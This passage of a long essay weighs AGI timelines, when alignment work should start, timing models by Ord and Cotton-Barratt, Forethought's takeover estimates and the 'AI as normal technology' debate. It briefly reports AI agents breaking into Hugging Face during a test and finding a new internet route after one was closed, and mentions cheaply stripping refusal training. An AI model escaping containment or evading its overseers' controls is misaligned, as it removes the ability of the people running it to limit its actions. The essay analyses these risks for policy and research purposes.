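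The complaint that the numbers are invented is more serious. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that governments have to set priorities, and that they don't worry much about alien invasions. Russell had used aliens to make the opposite point. In his story, which TIME retells, a superior civilisation emails humanity to say it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and receives an automatic out-of-office reply. Colbourn adapted the story to a spacecraft with a 10% chance of being real. Each argument holds for the case it describes. Nobody has seen a spacecraft approaching, and governments would respond if astronomers did see one. The dispute is over whether today's AI systems are evidence comparable to such a sighting.

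Yarrow Bouchard, commenting under Chappell's post, added that nobody can check such probabilities. If a decade passes without AGI, someone who gave it a 2% chance and someone who gave it 0.002% can both claim to have been right. This is true of any single forecast of a rare event. A good record on smaller questions doesn't show that a forecaster can estimate the chance of human extinction.

Uncertain probabilities are no reason to assume that the danger is small. *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the mistake of assuming that because nobody knows what will happen, everything will be fine. Someone who equally trusts a forecaster who says 40% and one who says 0.1% should plan on about 20%, the average of the two. Nearly all of that average comes from the higher estimate.

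Invented numbers can also do harm through that influence. If a person gives 1% weight to anyone who claims a 50% chance of disaster, they must give every such disaster at least a 0.5% chance. Bouchard made this point using religion. Many intelligent people are religious, but outsiders don't feel obliged to act on their claims about the universe. Mathers replied that AGI, unlike the supernatural, wouldn't break any known law of physics, and that some of the world's largest companies are trying to build it. His reply is a good reason to give AGI forecasts more weight than prophecies, but it doesn't establish how much more.

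### How much evidence does a low starting point require?

Fergusq mainly objected that superintelligence will not arrive in most decades, so each decade deserves a probability far below 1% until evidence raises it. Another commenter, under *AI Risk timelines*, put the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 at much less than 1 in 10,000. With the illustrative figures, a chance of 1 in 10,000 gives 400 expected lives, which would be too few to justify a large programme.

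Raising the probability that AGI is near from a prior of 0.1% to 10% would take evidence about 111 times as likely if AGI is near as if it is far off, because the odds would have to rise from 1:999 to 1:9. Three independent findings that were each five times as likely if AGI is near would be enough, since together they multiply the odds by 125. But if all three reflect one underlying trend, they may provide little more evidence than one finding, which would raise the probability only to about 0.5%.

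METR's time horizons, the surprises on benchmarks and the faster pace at Anthropic overlap in this way, since they all draw heavily on programming and other work that a computer can check. A person who starts at 0.1% could therefore reasonably end up anywhere between 0.5% and 10%. Fergusq would probably stay lower. He thought that current systems lacked abilities any AGI would need, such as recognising what they can't do and efficiently learning to do it, and that benchmarks did not measure progress towards those abilities.

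He compared today's excitement to that of 1843, when Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's planned computer could do. A century passed before engineers completed ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer. Chappell replied that Lovelace could have given rapid progress a 1% chance while still expecting it to stall. He also argued that superintelligence is more likely to arrive in a decade when AI is already surprising people and experts take the possibility seriously. He is persuasive that the starting point is different today, since Babbage never finished his machine, whereas companies already sell systems that can complete days of skilled programming work.

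A very low probability also needs evidence. Someone who says "1 in 10,000" is claiming to be wrong only about once in 10,000 equally confident statements. Most forecasters have underestimated AI progress over the past two years, and few people have a record that supports such confidence about the next ten years.

### What if the work removes none of the risk?

If the work removes none of the risk, the result is zero, however likely AGI is. Ng and fergusq both claimed, in effect, that it would remove none.

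Ng had more reason to say so in 2015, when there were no capable general-purpose models to study. Researchers can now produce dangerous behaviour in a model and test ways to prevent it. Anthropic did this when it found that telling a model that cheating was acceptable stopped the wider misbehaviour. It is now hard to argue that no useful work exists, but nobody knows how much of this work would carry over to AGI, so one could still argue that very little would.

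The relevant share of the risk is the part that additional work would remove. If the people already in the field are doing the most promising projects, doubling their number won't double the benefit. Fergusq argues that the problem already attracts plenty of people and money. Someone who agrees might accept that the first thousand researchers were worth paying for and still doubt that the next thousand would be.

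The share could be negative. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that much alignment work speeds up progress towards dangerous capabilities. He thinks the central danger is the power that superintelligence would give to anyone who had it, such as a cult that wanted to design a deadly virus. Companies can train a model to refuse such requests, but others can cheaply remove that training. He cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that making an openly available model much more helpful for producing pandemic agents cost only a few hundred dollars. The methods that make a model safe can also help people build less safe ones.

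If the work increased the risk by 0.1%, the original calculation would give a loss of 80,000 lives. A higher chance of AGI would then make the work more harmful, so a short timeline would be a reason to stop it. Nielsen's argument applies much better to some kinds of work than to others. Training a model to follow instructions also makes it a better product, which attracts money for the next model. A test that reveals when a model is hiding something does less to improve the product and may give people a reason to delay its release.

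His argument also implies that alignment can remove only part of the danger, even when it works. If half of the danger comes from people who misuse obedient AI, a method that removes 2% of the risk from disobedient AI removes only 1% of the total. Reducing the risk from misuse would require other measures, such as controlling laboratory equipment that could make a virus.

### People alive now and people not yet born

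All these calculations count only people alive today. Colbourn mentions future generations but emphasizes current lives, and Chappell's 1% argument doesn't depend on counting people not yet born. Someone who cares nothing about the distant future can therefore accept either argument.

Counting future generations lowers the required probability of AGI. If human extinction would also prevent a trillion future lives, the number of people at stake rises from 8 billion to just over a trillion. In the comparison with a project that saves 100,000 lives, the chance of AGI that would justify the work falls from 2.5% to 0.02%. Whether to accept the lower figure is a moral question, because it counts people never existing as a loss, and not only the deaths of people who exist. The lower figure also applies only to extinction or something equally permanent, because a catastrophe that killed a billion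 people might leave later generations almost as numerous as they would otherwise have been.

Those future people might also never live. If humanity faced a 10% risk of extinction every century, it would survive nine more centuries on average, and removing all of this century's risk would raise that to only ten. If the risk instead fell to 0.1% a century after this one, removing this century's 10% would add about 100 centuries. The argument from future generations is therefore strong only if the danger is temporary. Well-aligned AI might make later disasters easier to prevent, but this is unproven.

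The date of AGI's arrival matters more to a person who counts only people alive today. Many of them will have died of other causes by 2080, so AGI that arrives then is less of a worry, even if it is certain to come. For a person who also counts future people, a catastrophe in 2080 is about as bad as one in 2030. Dai's fear that human values may shape only a small share of the universe rests mostly on this longer view, as does his argument for starting work that could take a century.

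## Could alignment work wait until AGI is closer?

Someone can agree that AGI is likely enough to justify alignment work and still prefer to start later. This would contradict premise 4, that starting the work now reduces the harm more than starting it later. Whether that premise is true depends on the kind of work.

### What people gain by waiting

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), explained why the same work can be worth more when done later. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take and what would help, a problem he called nearsightedness. A researcher who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may then learn that AI was not the biggest danger, that she chose the wrong part of the problem, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved it anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that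 specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of later research.

The technology has since changed as much as this argument implied it would. In the March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord pointed out that nine years earlier there were no large language models and no transformers, the type of network those models use. Anyone who had designed a safety method specifically for the AI of 2014 would probably have had to start again.

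Later researchers also have better tools. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky estimated that one computer science graduate could do in a week anything the whole research community could do with neural networks about five years earlier. He meant this as a warning that AGI could be closer than it feels to the engineers struggling to build it. But better tools make safety research easier too, which is a reason to wait.

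The most powerful of those tools may be AI itself. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers are an early example, and a funder could one day hire thousands of copies of a good AI researcher without training any of them. This plan works only if such AI arrives long enough before systems too capable for it to control. *My AI Opinions*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, estimates the length of a similar gap, from AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. It gives a 25% chance that the gap is shorter than one year, a 50% chance that it is shorter than four, and a 75% chance that it is shorter than ten.

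If AI made a 15-year alignment programme ten times as fast, the programme would take 18 months. On those odds, there is at least a one in four chance that the gap would be too short. If AI couldn't speed up five of the 15 years, because they go on long trials or on persuading governments to agree, the programme would take six years and the gap would probably be too short. AI can start helping before the gap opens, which improves these odds, but leaving all the work to AI would still be risky.

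### Which work gains from an early start?

Ord did not conclude that people should put off everything. His argument sorts the work roughly as follows:

| Kind of work | Better early or late? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out which dangers and methods matter most | Early | A correction improves all the work that follows it |
| Training people and improving organisations | Early | They can use the improvement for longer |
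| Recruiting, raising money and founding a field | Early | New members bring in more members |
| Research in which each step needs the one before | Early enough to finish | Extra people can't do the steps at the same time |
| Detailed research on one danger or one type of system | Late | People will know more about what they need |

Ord thought that an hour spent building a movement early on could well produce a hundred hours of work later. His 2026 essay gives the example of Allan Dafoe, who was trying to found a field called AI governance when Ord met him about ten years earlier. Ord did not know what the phrase meant. Governments now compete for the advice of the field's hundreds of practitioners, and spending more money could not have produced that many in a year.

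Ord was least sure about research that has to proceed in sequence. Builders can't put up the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth, and deep research may also have to be done in order, but the business examples he knew of involved delays of only a couple of years. He also saw a case for some early research on specific dangers, because it can show whether a danger is credible and win the respect of academics who would otherwise ignore the subject.

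In 2014, Ord advised spending the next decade mainly on finding direction and building capacity, then moving towards direct research. He based this on a survey in which the median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040. That decade is over, so direct research is now due even on his original schedule. By March 2026, his own median date for AI that transforms the world was 2038.

### What a five-year delay costs

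Suppose an alignment programme takes 15 years and is useless until it is complete. If AGI has the same chance p of arriving each year, the chance that it arrives before the programme ends is

1 − (1 − p)^T

where T is the number of years from now until the programme ends.

| Yearly chance of AGI | AGI comes first if work starts now | AGI comes first if work starts in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 54% | 64% |
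| 2% | 26% | 33% |

At 5% a year, the delay lowers the chance of finishing in time from 46% to 36%, so the programme loses 23% of its expected value. At 2% a year, it loses about 10%. Waiting would still be worthwhile if it made the finished work at least 1.3 times as good at 5%, or 1.11 times as good at 2%. If nearsightedness reduces the value of early work as much as Ord suggested, the improvement from waiting would easily exceed both thresholds for detailed research on a particular kind of system.

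Waiting could also make the work faster. But if a programme that started now would take 15 years, one that started in five years would have to take only ten to finish by the same date. Better tools might speed up experiments that much, but they are less likely to do the same for training a generation of researchers or negotiating a treaty.

People sometimes give up on slow projects too readily. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have an effect, and puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. *Enough about AI timelines* (2025) describes people who treated the median date as a cut-off. They abandoned good projects because the benefits would not peak until 2029, then spent months looking for quicker and worse ones.

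However, an early start is not enough by itself. At a 5% yearly chance of AGI, there is a 54% chance that AGI comes first even if the programme starts today. If governments or companies slowed AI development enough to halve the yearly chance to 2.5%, the chance that AGI comes first would fall to 32%, a bigger improvement than starting five years earlier. One commenter on *Broad Timelines* argued on similar grounds that people worried about AI put too much effort into solving alignment and too little into gaining time.

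### Why uncertain dates favour some early work

Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that an extra researcher makes a bigger difference if AGI comes early, a consideration Ord had left out. This is because only people already working on safety can help if AGI comes early, while many others will have decades to contribute if it comes late. The argument doesn't hold if the problem is so hard that nobody could solve it before an early AGI arrives.

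Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, assumed that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of the work on it adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. An extra year of work is then worth ten times as much when it joins a total of 100 years as when it joins a total of 1,000. He compared work aimed at AI that arrives within 20 years (S, for soon) with work aimed at AI that arrives in the 50 years after that (L, for later):

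value of S work ÷ value of L work = (p_S ÷ p_L) × (n_S ÷ n_L) × (r_L ÷ r_S)

Here p is the chance of facing that problem, n is how relevant today's work on it will turn out to be, and r is the total work it will have received by the time people need a solution. The median estimates from researchers at the institute were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, an extra unit of work on early AI was worth about three times as much as one on later AI, even though early AI seemed less than a quarter as likely.

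The formula assumes that work done today doesn't attract more work. Cotton-Barratt's other model assumes instead that effort keeps growing from whatever people have already put in, so a boost today has longer to grow if AI comes later. That extra growth offsets the smaller effect of each unit of work, so only the odds and the past effort on each problem matter. People had done about three times as much work on the later problem, so the ratio is 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes work on the later problem about 1.5 times as valuable. He expected the truth to lie between the two models.

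The numbers are very rough. Only five people estimated most of the ratios, and the first model gives 0.12 with everyone's lowest guesses and 153 with their highest. But the reason for giving early dates more weight than their probability alone would justify still holds, and it has become stronger for anyone whose timelines have shortened. If the two periods now seemed equally likely and the other guesses stayed the same, the factor in favour of early scenarios would be 15 in the first model and three in the second. The other guesses have probably changed too, since far more people now work on early scenarios than in 2015.

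Cotton-Barratt expected people to neglect scenarios in which AI arrives early, because nobody likes to look silly. If AI has a 1% chance of arriving soon, preparing for that has a 99% chance of looking like a waste afterwards. In 2026 Ord still thought that governments and academics did too little to prepare for an early arrival. He suspected that AI safety professionals might be focusing on it too much.

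### Waiting for a signal

People who want to wait usually assume they will be able to tell when to stop waiting. Robin Hanson's proposal depends on this assumption, because it has a few people keep watch until the relevant systems are visible. Yudkowsky argued that there would be no moment when people could tell that the wait was over.

Yudkowsky began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley had students fill out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students who sat with two actors pretending not to care. Yudkowsky thinks the students were less unsure about whether there was a fire than about whether they would look foolish for reacting. A fire alarm removes the fear of looking foolish because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, even though most alarms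 are false and smoke under a door is stronger evidence of fire.

Yudkowsky expected that people would always be able to explain away any sign that AGI was near. Experts close to a breakthrough have often failed to see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, two years before they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. These are selected cases, and plenty of people who said "fifty years" were right. Yudkowsky argued that not seeing how to do something feels the same two years before a breakthrough as fifty years before, so the feeling is a poor guide to the date.

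He also described a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. He argued that if they couldn't rule out much over two years, they had little basis for ruling out AGI over ten.

A commenter under the essay compared the problem to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The roller should always expect 20 more rolls, even just before the last one. Likewise, in the 5% case in the worked example, a forecaster who had the yearly chance right would still expect to wait 20 years on the day before AGI arrived. AI progress comes with more clues than a die roll does, but there may not be enough for everyone to agree.

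Another commenter observed that people obey fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. That suggests a partial solution: deciding in advance which signs will trigger which actions, as Sarma and colleagues proposed for planners. People can write such a plan without everyone agreeing that AGI is near, but they have to do that work before the signs appear. Yudkowsky similarly thought that anyone seriously planning to wait would have a schedule of what to start and when, and that anyone without one was just procrastinating.

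### Did the events of 2026 set off an alarm?

The July break-in at Hugging Face was a warning shot, as OpenAI called it. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* uses that term for an event such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. A fire alarm would instead be an achievement that people widely agree means AGI will soon follow. The break-in is a reason to worry about how agents behave, but it is weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive.

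METR's November report on Anthropic came closer to being an alarm because it concerned the speed of progress, but researchers soon disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI. Progress in maths did not produce agreement either. According to *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, people had earlier proposed chess, Go, the Turing test and other milestones as signs that AGI was near, but most people did not draw that conclusion when AI passed them all.

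Some people think AGI has already arrived. Ord mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* that argued that current AI should count as AGI, though he would set a higher bar. Other researchers still expect it to take decades. If researchers can't agree on whether AGI has arrived, they seem unlikely to agree on a sign that it is about to.

Yudkowsky therefore predicted the disagreement correctly. That doesn't show that AGI is close, because people would also disagree if it were 30 years away. He was less right about the fear of looking foolish. In a newsletter item headed "After the warning shots come the pleas", Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported that roughly 1,337 employees had asked the US government to help them pace AI progress. People inside the industry can now call for urgent action and find plenty of colleagues who agree, so for them the events of 2026 partly served as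 an alarm.

Governments would need early warning of the danger. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses" in the several years Congress can take to act. He has a commercial interest in AI, but slow legislation is a well-known problem. A parliament that waits until nobody doubts the danger would probably have only crude measures left.

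### Where does an extra person or pound do most good?

People in AI safety often say that work aimed at short timelines has the most leverage, meaning it would have the largest effect if that scenario came true. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) accepts two of their reasons, that fewer people work on those scenarios and that the risk of AI taking control is higher in them. But it argues that they overlook how preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is a good one.

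Forethought, a research organisation, compares three dates for full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, of 2035 and of 2045. It also distinguishes two ways to help. Takeover impact comes from lowering the chance that AI takes control, and trajectory impact comes from improving the future if AI doesn't:

takeover impact = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

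trajectory impact = improvement in that future × chance of avoiding a takeover

In an invented example, the best possible future is worth 100 and a future without a takeover is worth 50. Lowering the risk of takeover by two percentage points would then gain 1. If the chance of avoiding a takeover is 75%, raising the value of that future from 50 to 54 would gain 3. Preventing a coup by people who control powerful AI would be one way to raise that value.

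Two of the researchers, Mia and Will, made separate estimates to compare the value of the future across the three dates. Each row in the table assumes that AI has not taken over and that everything in the rows above went well.

| Estimates by Mia / Will | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A handful of people don't seize nearly all power | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as war or a pandemic | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
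| Enough people with good values have power | 57% / 16.0% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Society reflects well and reaches good compromises | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Value of the future (best possible = 1) | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Both think the future would be most valuable if AGI arrived in 2035. If it arrived in 2027, AI would probably improve so fast that a small group could seize power before institutions reacted. By 2045, they think China would be about as likely as the United States to lead, and they expect worse outcomes if an authoritarian state leads. They estimate that the future is worth 29% to 54% more if AGI arrives in 2035 than in 2027, and 58% to 93% more than if it arrives in 2045. Mia's 93% is probably too high, because her four estimates for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14, which would lower it to about 75%.

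A person who could lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore need to lower it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may well manage this. Funders are less likely to, since new projects can't absorb tens of billions of dollars within a year or two. With more time, they could build organisations and perhaps hire AI researchers. The effective altruism community, which has taken AI risk seriously for years, has grown by 10–25% a year. Eight more years at that pace would multiply its resources by two to six.

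For trajectory impact, Forethought tentatively prefers timelines of ten years or more. An AI takeover is less likely on longer timelines, because more people will have worked on preventing one and AI will probably improve more gradually. But shorter timelines also have advantages. AI safety researchers currently have unusually close ties to the leading companies, and current models may be unusually easy to align because they learn from human writing.

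None of this accounts for how likely each scenario is. Someone who thinks the 2035 scenario is three times as likely as the 2027 one would need to reduce risk about four or five times as much in the 2027 scenario to justify focusing on it. This difference in likelihood could easily outweigh the differences Forethought calculated.

The researchers describe many of their numbers as "illegible guesses" and say a different date might have come out best if they had made the estimates on another day. Mia and Will differ by a factor of more than three on how likely it is that people with good enough values would hold power. They agree on the ranking, but this is weak confirmation because they discussed the same considerations. Forethought puts more weight on the basic idea that the calculation should include the value of the future.

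Another commenter on *Broad Timelines* still thought most people should plan for short timelines. The commenter argued that it is easier to plan for a world that resembles the present one, and that work aimed at an early date usually remains useful if AGI comes late, while work aimed at a late date often does little good if AGI comes early. This is a practical reason to start with the early scenarios when it is unclear where work would have the most effect. It doesn't apply to all work, since a programme for school pupils can help only if AGI comes late.

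### Does anybody need a better date?

If so much work is useful under any timeline, researchers may be spending too much effort forecasting AGI. Miles Brundage (2022), who worked on AI policy at OpenAI but was giving his own view, argued that they were in *Why AGI Timeline Research Discourse Might Be Overrated*. Surveys had already shown that experts found AGI this century plausible, and he doubted that slightly better surveys would convince anyone still unconvinced.

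He mainly argued that most of the necessary actions don't depend on when AGI arrives. Whether it is ten years away or thirty, he thought companies should assess the risks of their systems more rigorously and coordinate with one another, and governments should begin serious regulation. He gave an example from OpenAI, where he and his colleagues had correctly expected large improvements in language and image generation between 2020 and 2022. Their foresight didn't help them prepare much, because they still had to examine each system when it appeared and get the attention of people who had ignored the forecasts.

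A commenter replied that the value of expensive projects does depend on when AGI arrives. If a project is useful only if AGI arrives within ten years, doubling the chance of that justifies spending twice as much for the same result. Brundage accepted that the case for funding a preferred AI company could depend more on timelines than the case for the policies he had in mind. He later changed his mind about part of the argument because he came to believe that most policymakers won't act unless a situation seems urgent to them. In late 2024, he wrote in *Time's Up for AI Policy* that AI better than people in nearly every cognitive domain was "almost certain" within a few years.

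AGI timelines matter most to people choosing what to work on. One technical researcher told Brundage that if AGI were five years away, he would scale up the best existing methods despite their flaws. With ten years, he would look for new ideas that others could scale up later, and with twenty, he would put more effort into mentoring and building the field. He thought the difference between five and ten years mattered a great deal, and the difference between 20 and 25 much less. Informed forecasts in late 2026 still range from a couple of years to several decades, so he can't use them to choose among these plans. A field with thousands of people can pursue all three at once, with more people on the five-year plan than the probability of AGI arriving that soon would justify by itself.

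## What would be lost by acting early if AGI is far off or spreads slowly?

If AGI turns out to be fifty years away, a researcher who spent five years preparing for it will have wasted some of that time. A government that banned advanced AI for the same reason would have denied its people the technology's benefits in the meantime. Premise 5, that the work sacrifices less than it protects, is therefore much easier to defend for research than for restrictions.

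The best-known argument against restrictions applies even if AGI is near. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even very capable AI would take decades to transform the economy and society.

### Why a powerful technology can spread slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they do expect AI to change a great deal. They think people can keep AI as a tool without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and they reject the view that it is something like a new species that may escape human control.

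They divide the path from the laboratory to the wider world into four stages, and each has its own brakes. This table follows Narayanan's slides, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, for a World Bank conference:

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Building products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps users | Capable systems are often unreliable |
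| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps | Surveys | People need time to learn how to use it |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

An AI model can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions, and a tool that invents court cases is of little use to them. Even a reliable tool may achieve less than its buyers hope. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor point out that competing lawyers may use any time they save to outdo one another, with little benefit to society. Institutions can also be slow to change. Air traffic controllers still rely on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite its obvious drawbacks.

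None of this requires AI to stop improving. Narayanan and Kapoor write that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic people are to their view, so METR's rising time horizons don't refute it.

Their thesis is more vulnerable to recursive self-improvement. They think most limits on AI's power lie outside the system, in what people let it do and what it can learn only from use, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. But they accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 conference keynote, Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs, though he still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. An August 2026 essay in *At a glance*, their list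 of essays, presents two case studies as early evidence that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. METR's November finding that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled therefore challenges their thesis more than any benchmark score does.

Their forecast of decades also describes a median outcome, and they give no probabilities. A government that accepted it would still have to decide what to do about the chance of much faster change.

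In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan told Persuasion that existential threats were a valid worry and that he was glad people were studying them. He mainly objects to people who want governments to restrict AI because of such worries.

### Is AI spreading slowly so far?

According to Narayanan's slides, about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. If AI makes people 25% more productive during those hours, productivity across the workforce rises by only 0.125–0.875%, the range he gives.

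The guide adds other examples from 2025 and earlier. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but a year later it had apparently reached only 200 million. In 2023, 11% of American doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, and 12% did in 2024. Nearly a year after OpenAI first released reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day.

That last example also shows how quickly a barrier can disappear. When OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose automatically between ordinary and reasoning models, use of reasoning models rose dramatically without anyone having to retrain users or change a law.

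More recent evidence is mixed. AI companies' revenue has grown faster than superforecasters expected, but in November TheZvi's *AI #193* quoted Samuel Hammond's estimate that only about half of the Fortune 500 had adopted AI, with very low spending. Dean Ball of OpenAI added that he still came across Fortune 100 companies with no coding agents. These are remarks rather than survey results, but neither man had an obvious reason to understate adoption.

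Adoption has been fastest inside the AI companies. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites Anthropic's claim in May that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its software. An AI company can use a better model in its own research without waiting for a court to change its rules or a hospital to retrain its staff. Slow adoption elsewhere is therefore poor evidence about how quickly AI research will speed up, though it is good evidence about jobs and economic growth.

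### Harm that doesn't wait for adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor claim in their guide that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not while they develop it. The July break-in at Hugging Face is a counterexample, because an unreleased research model carried out most of it during a test. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that OpenAI had in effect deployed the agents by running them on computers with a route to the internet. But if a laboratory test counts as deployment, a regulator who acts only when a company releases a product will sometimes act too late.

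Criminals don't have to wait for AI to be widely adopted either. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI really was a normal technology. Kapoor and Narayanan's reply that May, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, says he agreed that jobs would change slowly but thought the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons justified extraordinary restrictions on what companies may release.

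They concede that an attacker can skip slow organisational change. Their argument about misuse rests instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on the drawbacks of restrictions. They call a government measure more extraordinary the more it acts on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who did not cause them, and bypasses normal lawmaking.

Nuclear non-proliferation has taken an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. It was at least partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no comparably scarce ingredient. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that openly available models trail the best closed ones by months. A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities scarce would have to restrict open models, then ordinary customers' access to closed ones, and might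 eventually control what researchers publish. If somebody then found a much cheaper way to train such models, the harm would come suddenly, and society would be unprepared for it.

Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, which is a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. When self-copying programs began to spread across the internet, engineers improved browsers and operating systems, automated their tests, repaired flaws faster and paid people to report new ones, rather than restricting access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend screening orders for synthetic biology and tracking dangerous materials to defend against biological attacks, because an attacker with AI's advice still needs supplies, equipment and practical skill.

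Resilience works well where the first attacks do limited damage and defenders learn from them, but it offers much less protection if the first attack kills millions. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers had the advantage for a while in the internet's early years, and that the US government is bad at the slow coordination that resilience requires.

Restriction and resilience can also work together. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner observes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. She calls this interval an "adaptation buffer", during which people can build defences. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly accept that voluntary tests before release could give defenders more time. A delay of a few months helps little unless people use it to prepare.

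Misuse is only part of the danger. In July 2026, OpenAI closed one of its agents' routes to the internet, and the agents found another. That makes it difficult to accept what Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, that people can control AI without aligning it and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

### Right about direction, wrong about speed?

People who expect AGI soon tend to believe that AI will automate AI research within a few years, that this will quickly produce systems far beyond human ability, and that such systems will transform the world almost at once. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, argues that each belief combines a claim about direction with a claim about speed and scale. He is broadly sympathetic to sceptics such as Narayanan, but he thinks none of their strongest arguments is decisive, and that these arguments show at most that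 change will be slower, more gradual and more uneven.

Williams also thinks responsible sceptics have to accept how quickly AI's capabilities are improving. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did so in July 2025. In the week Williams wrote, a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he had worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem. Williams reports that others have independently verified the proof.

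His distinction is useful for deciding when research should start. Suppose one person expects AGI in two years, and a sceptic who thinks everything will take five times as long expects it in ten. If alignment needs 15 years of work, both should think the work is already late. The distinction helps less with restrictions, because the losses they cause grow with every year they stay in force, and a sceptic expects them to stay in force for longer before they prevent anything.

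Some sceptics also dispute where AI is heading, not only how fast. Narayanan and Kapoor call the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent, and they doubt that AI will greatly outperform trained people at most real tasks. They predict, for example, that it won't meaningfully outperform teams of trained people at forecasting elections. Williams's argument can't settle that disagreement, but testing predictions like this one eventually might.

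### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Acting early may also divert attention from the risks AI already poses. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editors of *Nature*, who in 2023 urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They called fearmongering about existential risk unconstructive and wanted serious discussion of "actual risks" instead.

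According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of Britain's House of Lords similarly said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material and disinformation. The committee did not rule out catastrophe, and it noted the lack of early-warning signs. The article argues that wealthy countries' fear of extinction draws investment into the digital economy while people elsewhere bear the harm, and that misinformation has already done damage in places such as Kenya.

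The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this charge with three online experiments in 2024. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Two other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

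Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter. If the distraction charge were right, people who had read about extinction should have worried less about immediate harms than the control group did. The table shows how far their ratings of immediate harms differed:

| Rating of immediate harms | First result | Result in the third experiment |
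|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 (first experiment, P < 0.01) | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| Likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 (second experiment, P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |
| Impact (1–10) | −0.42 (second experiment, P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |

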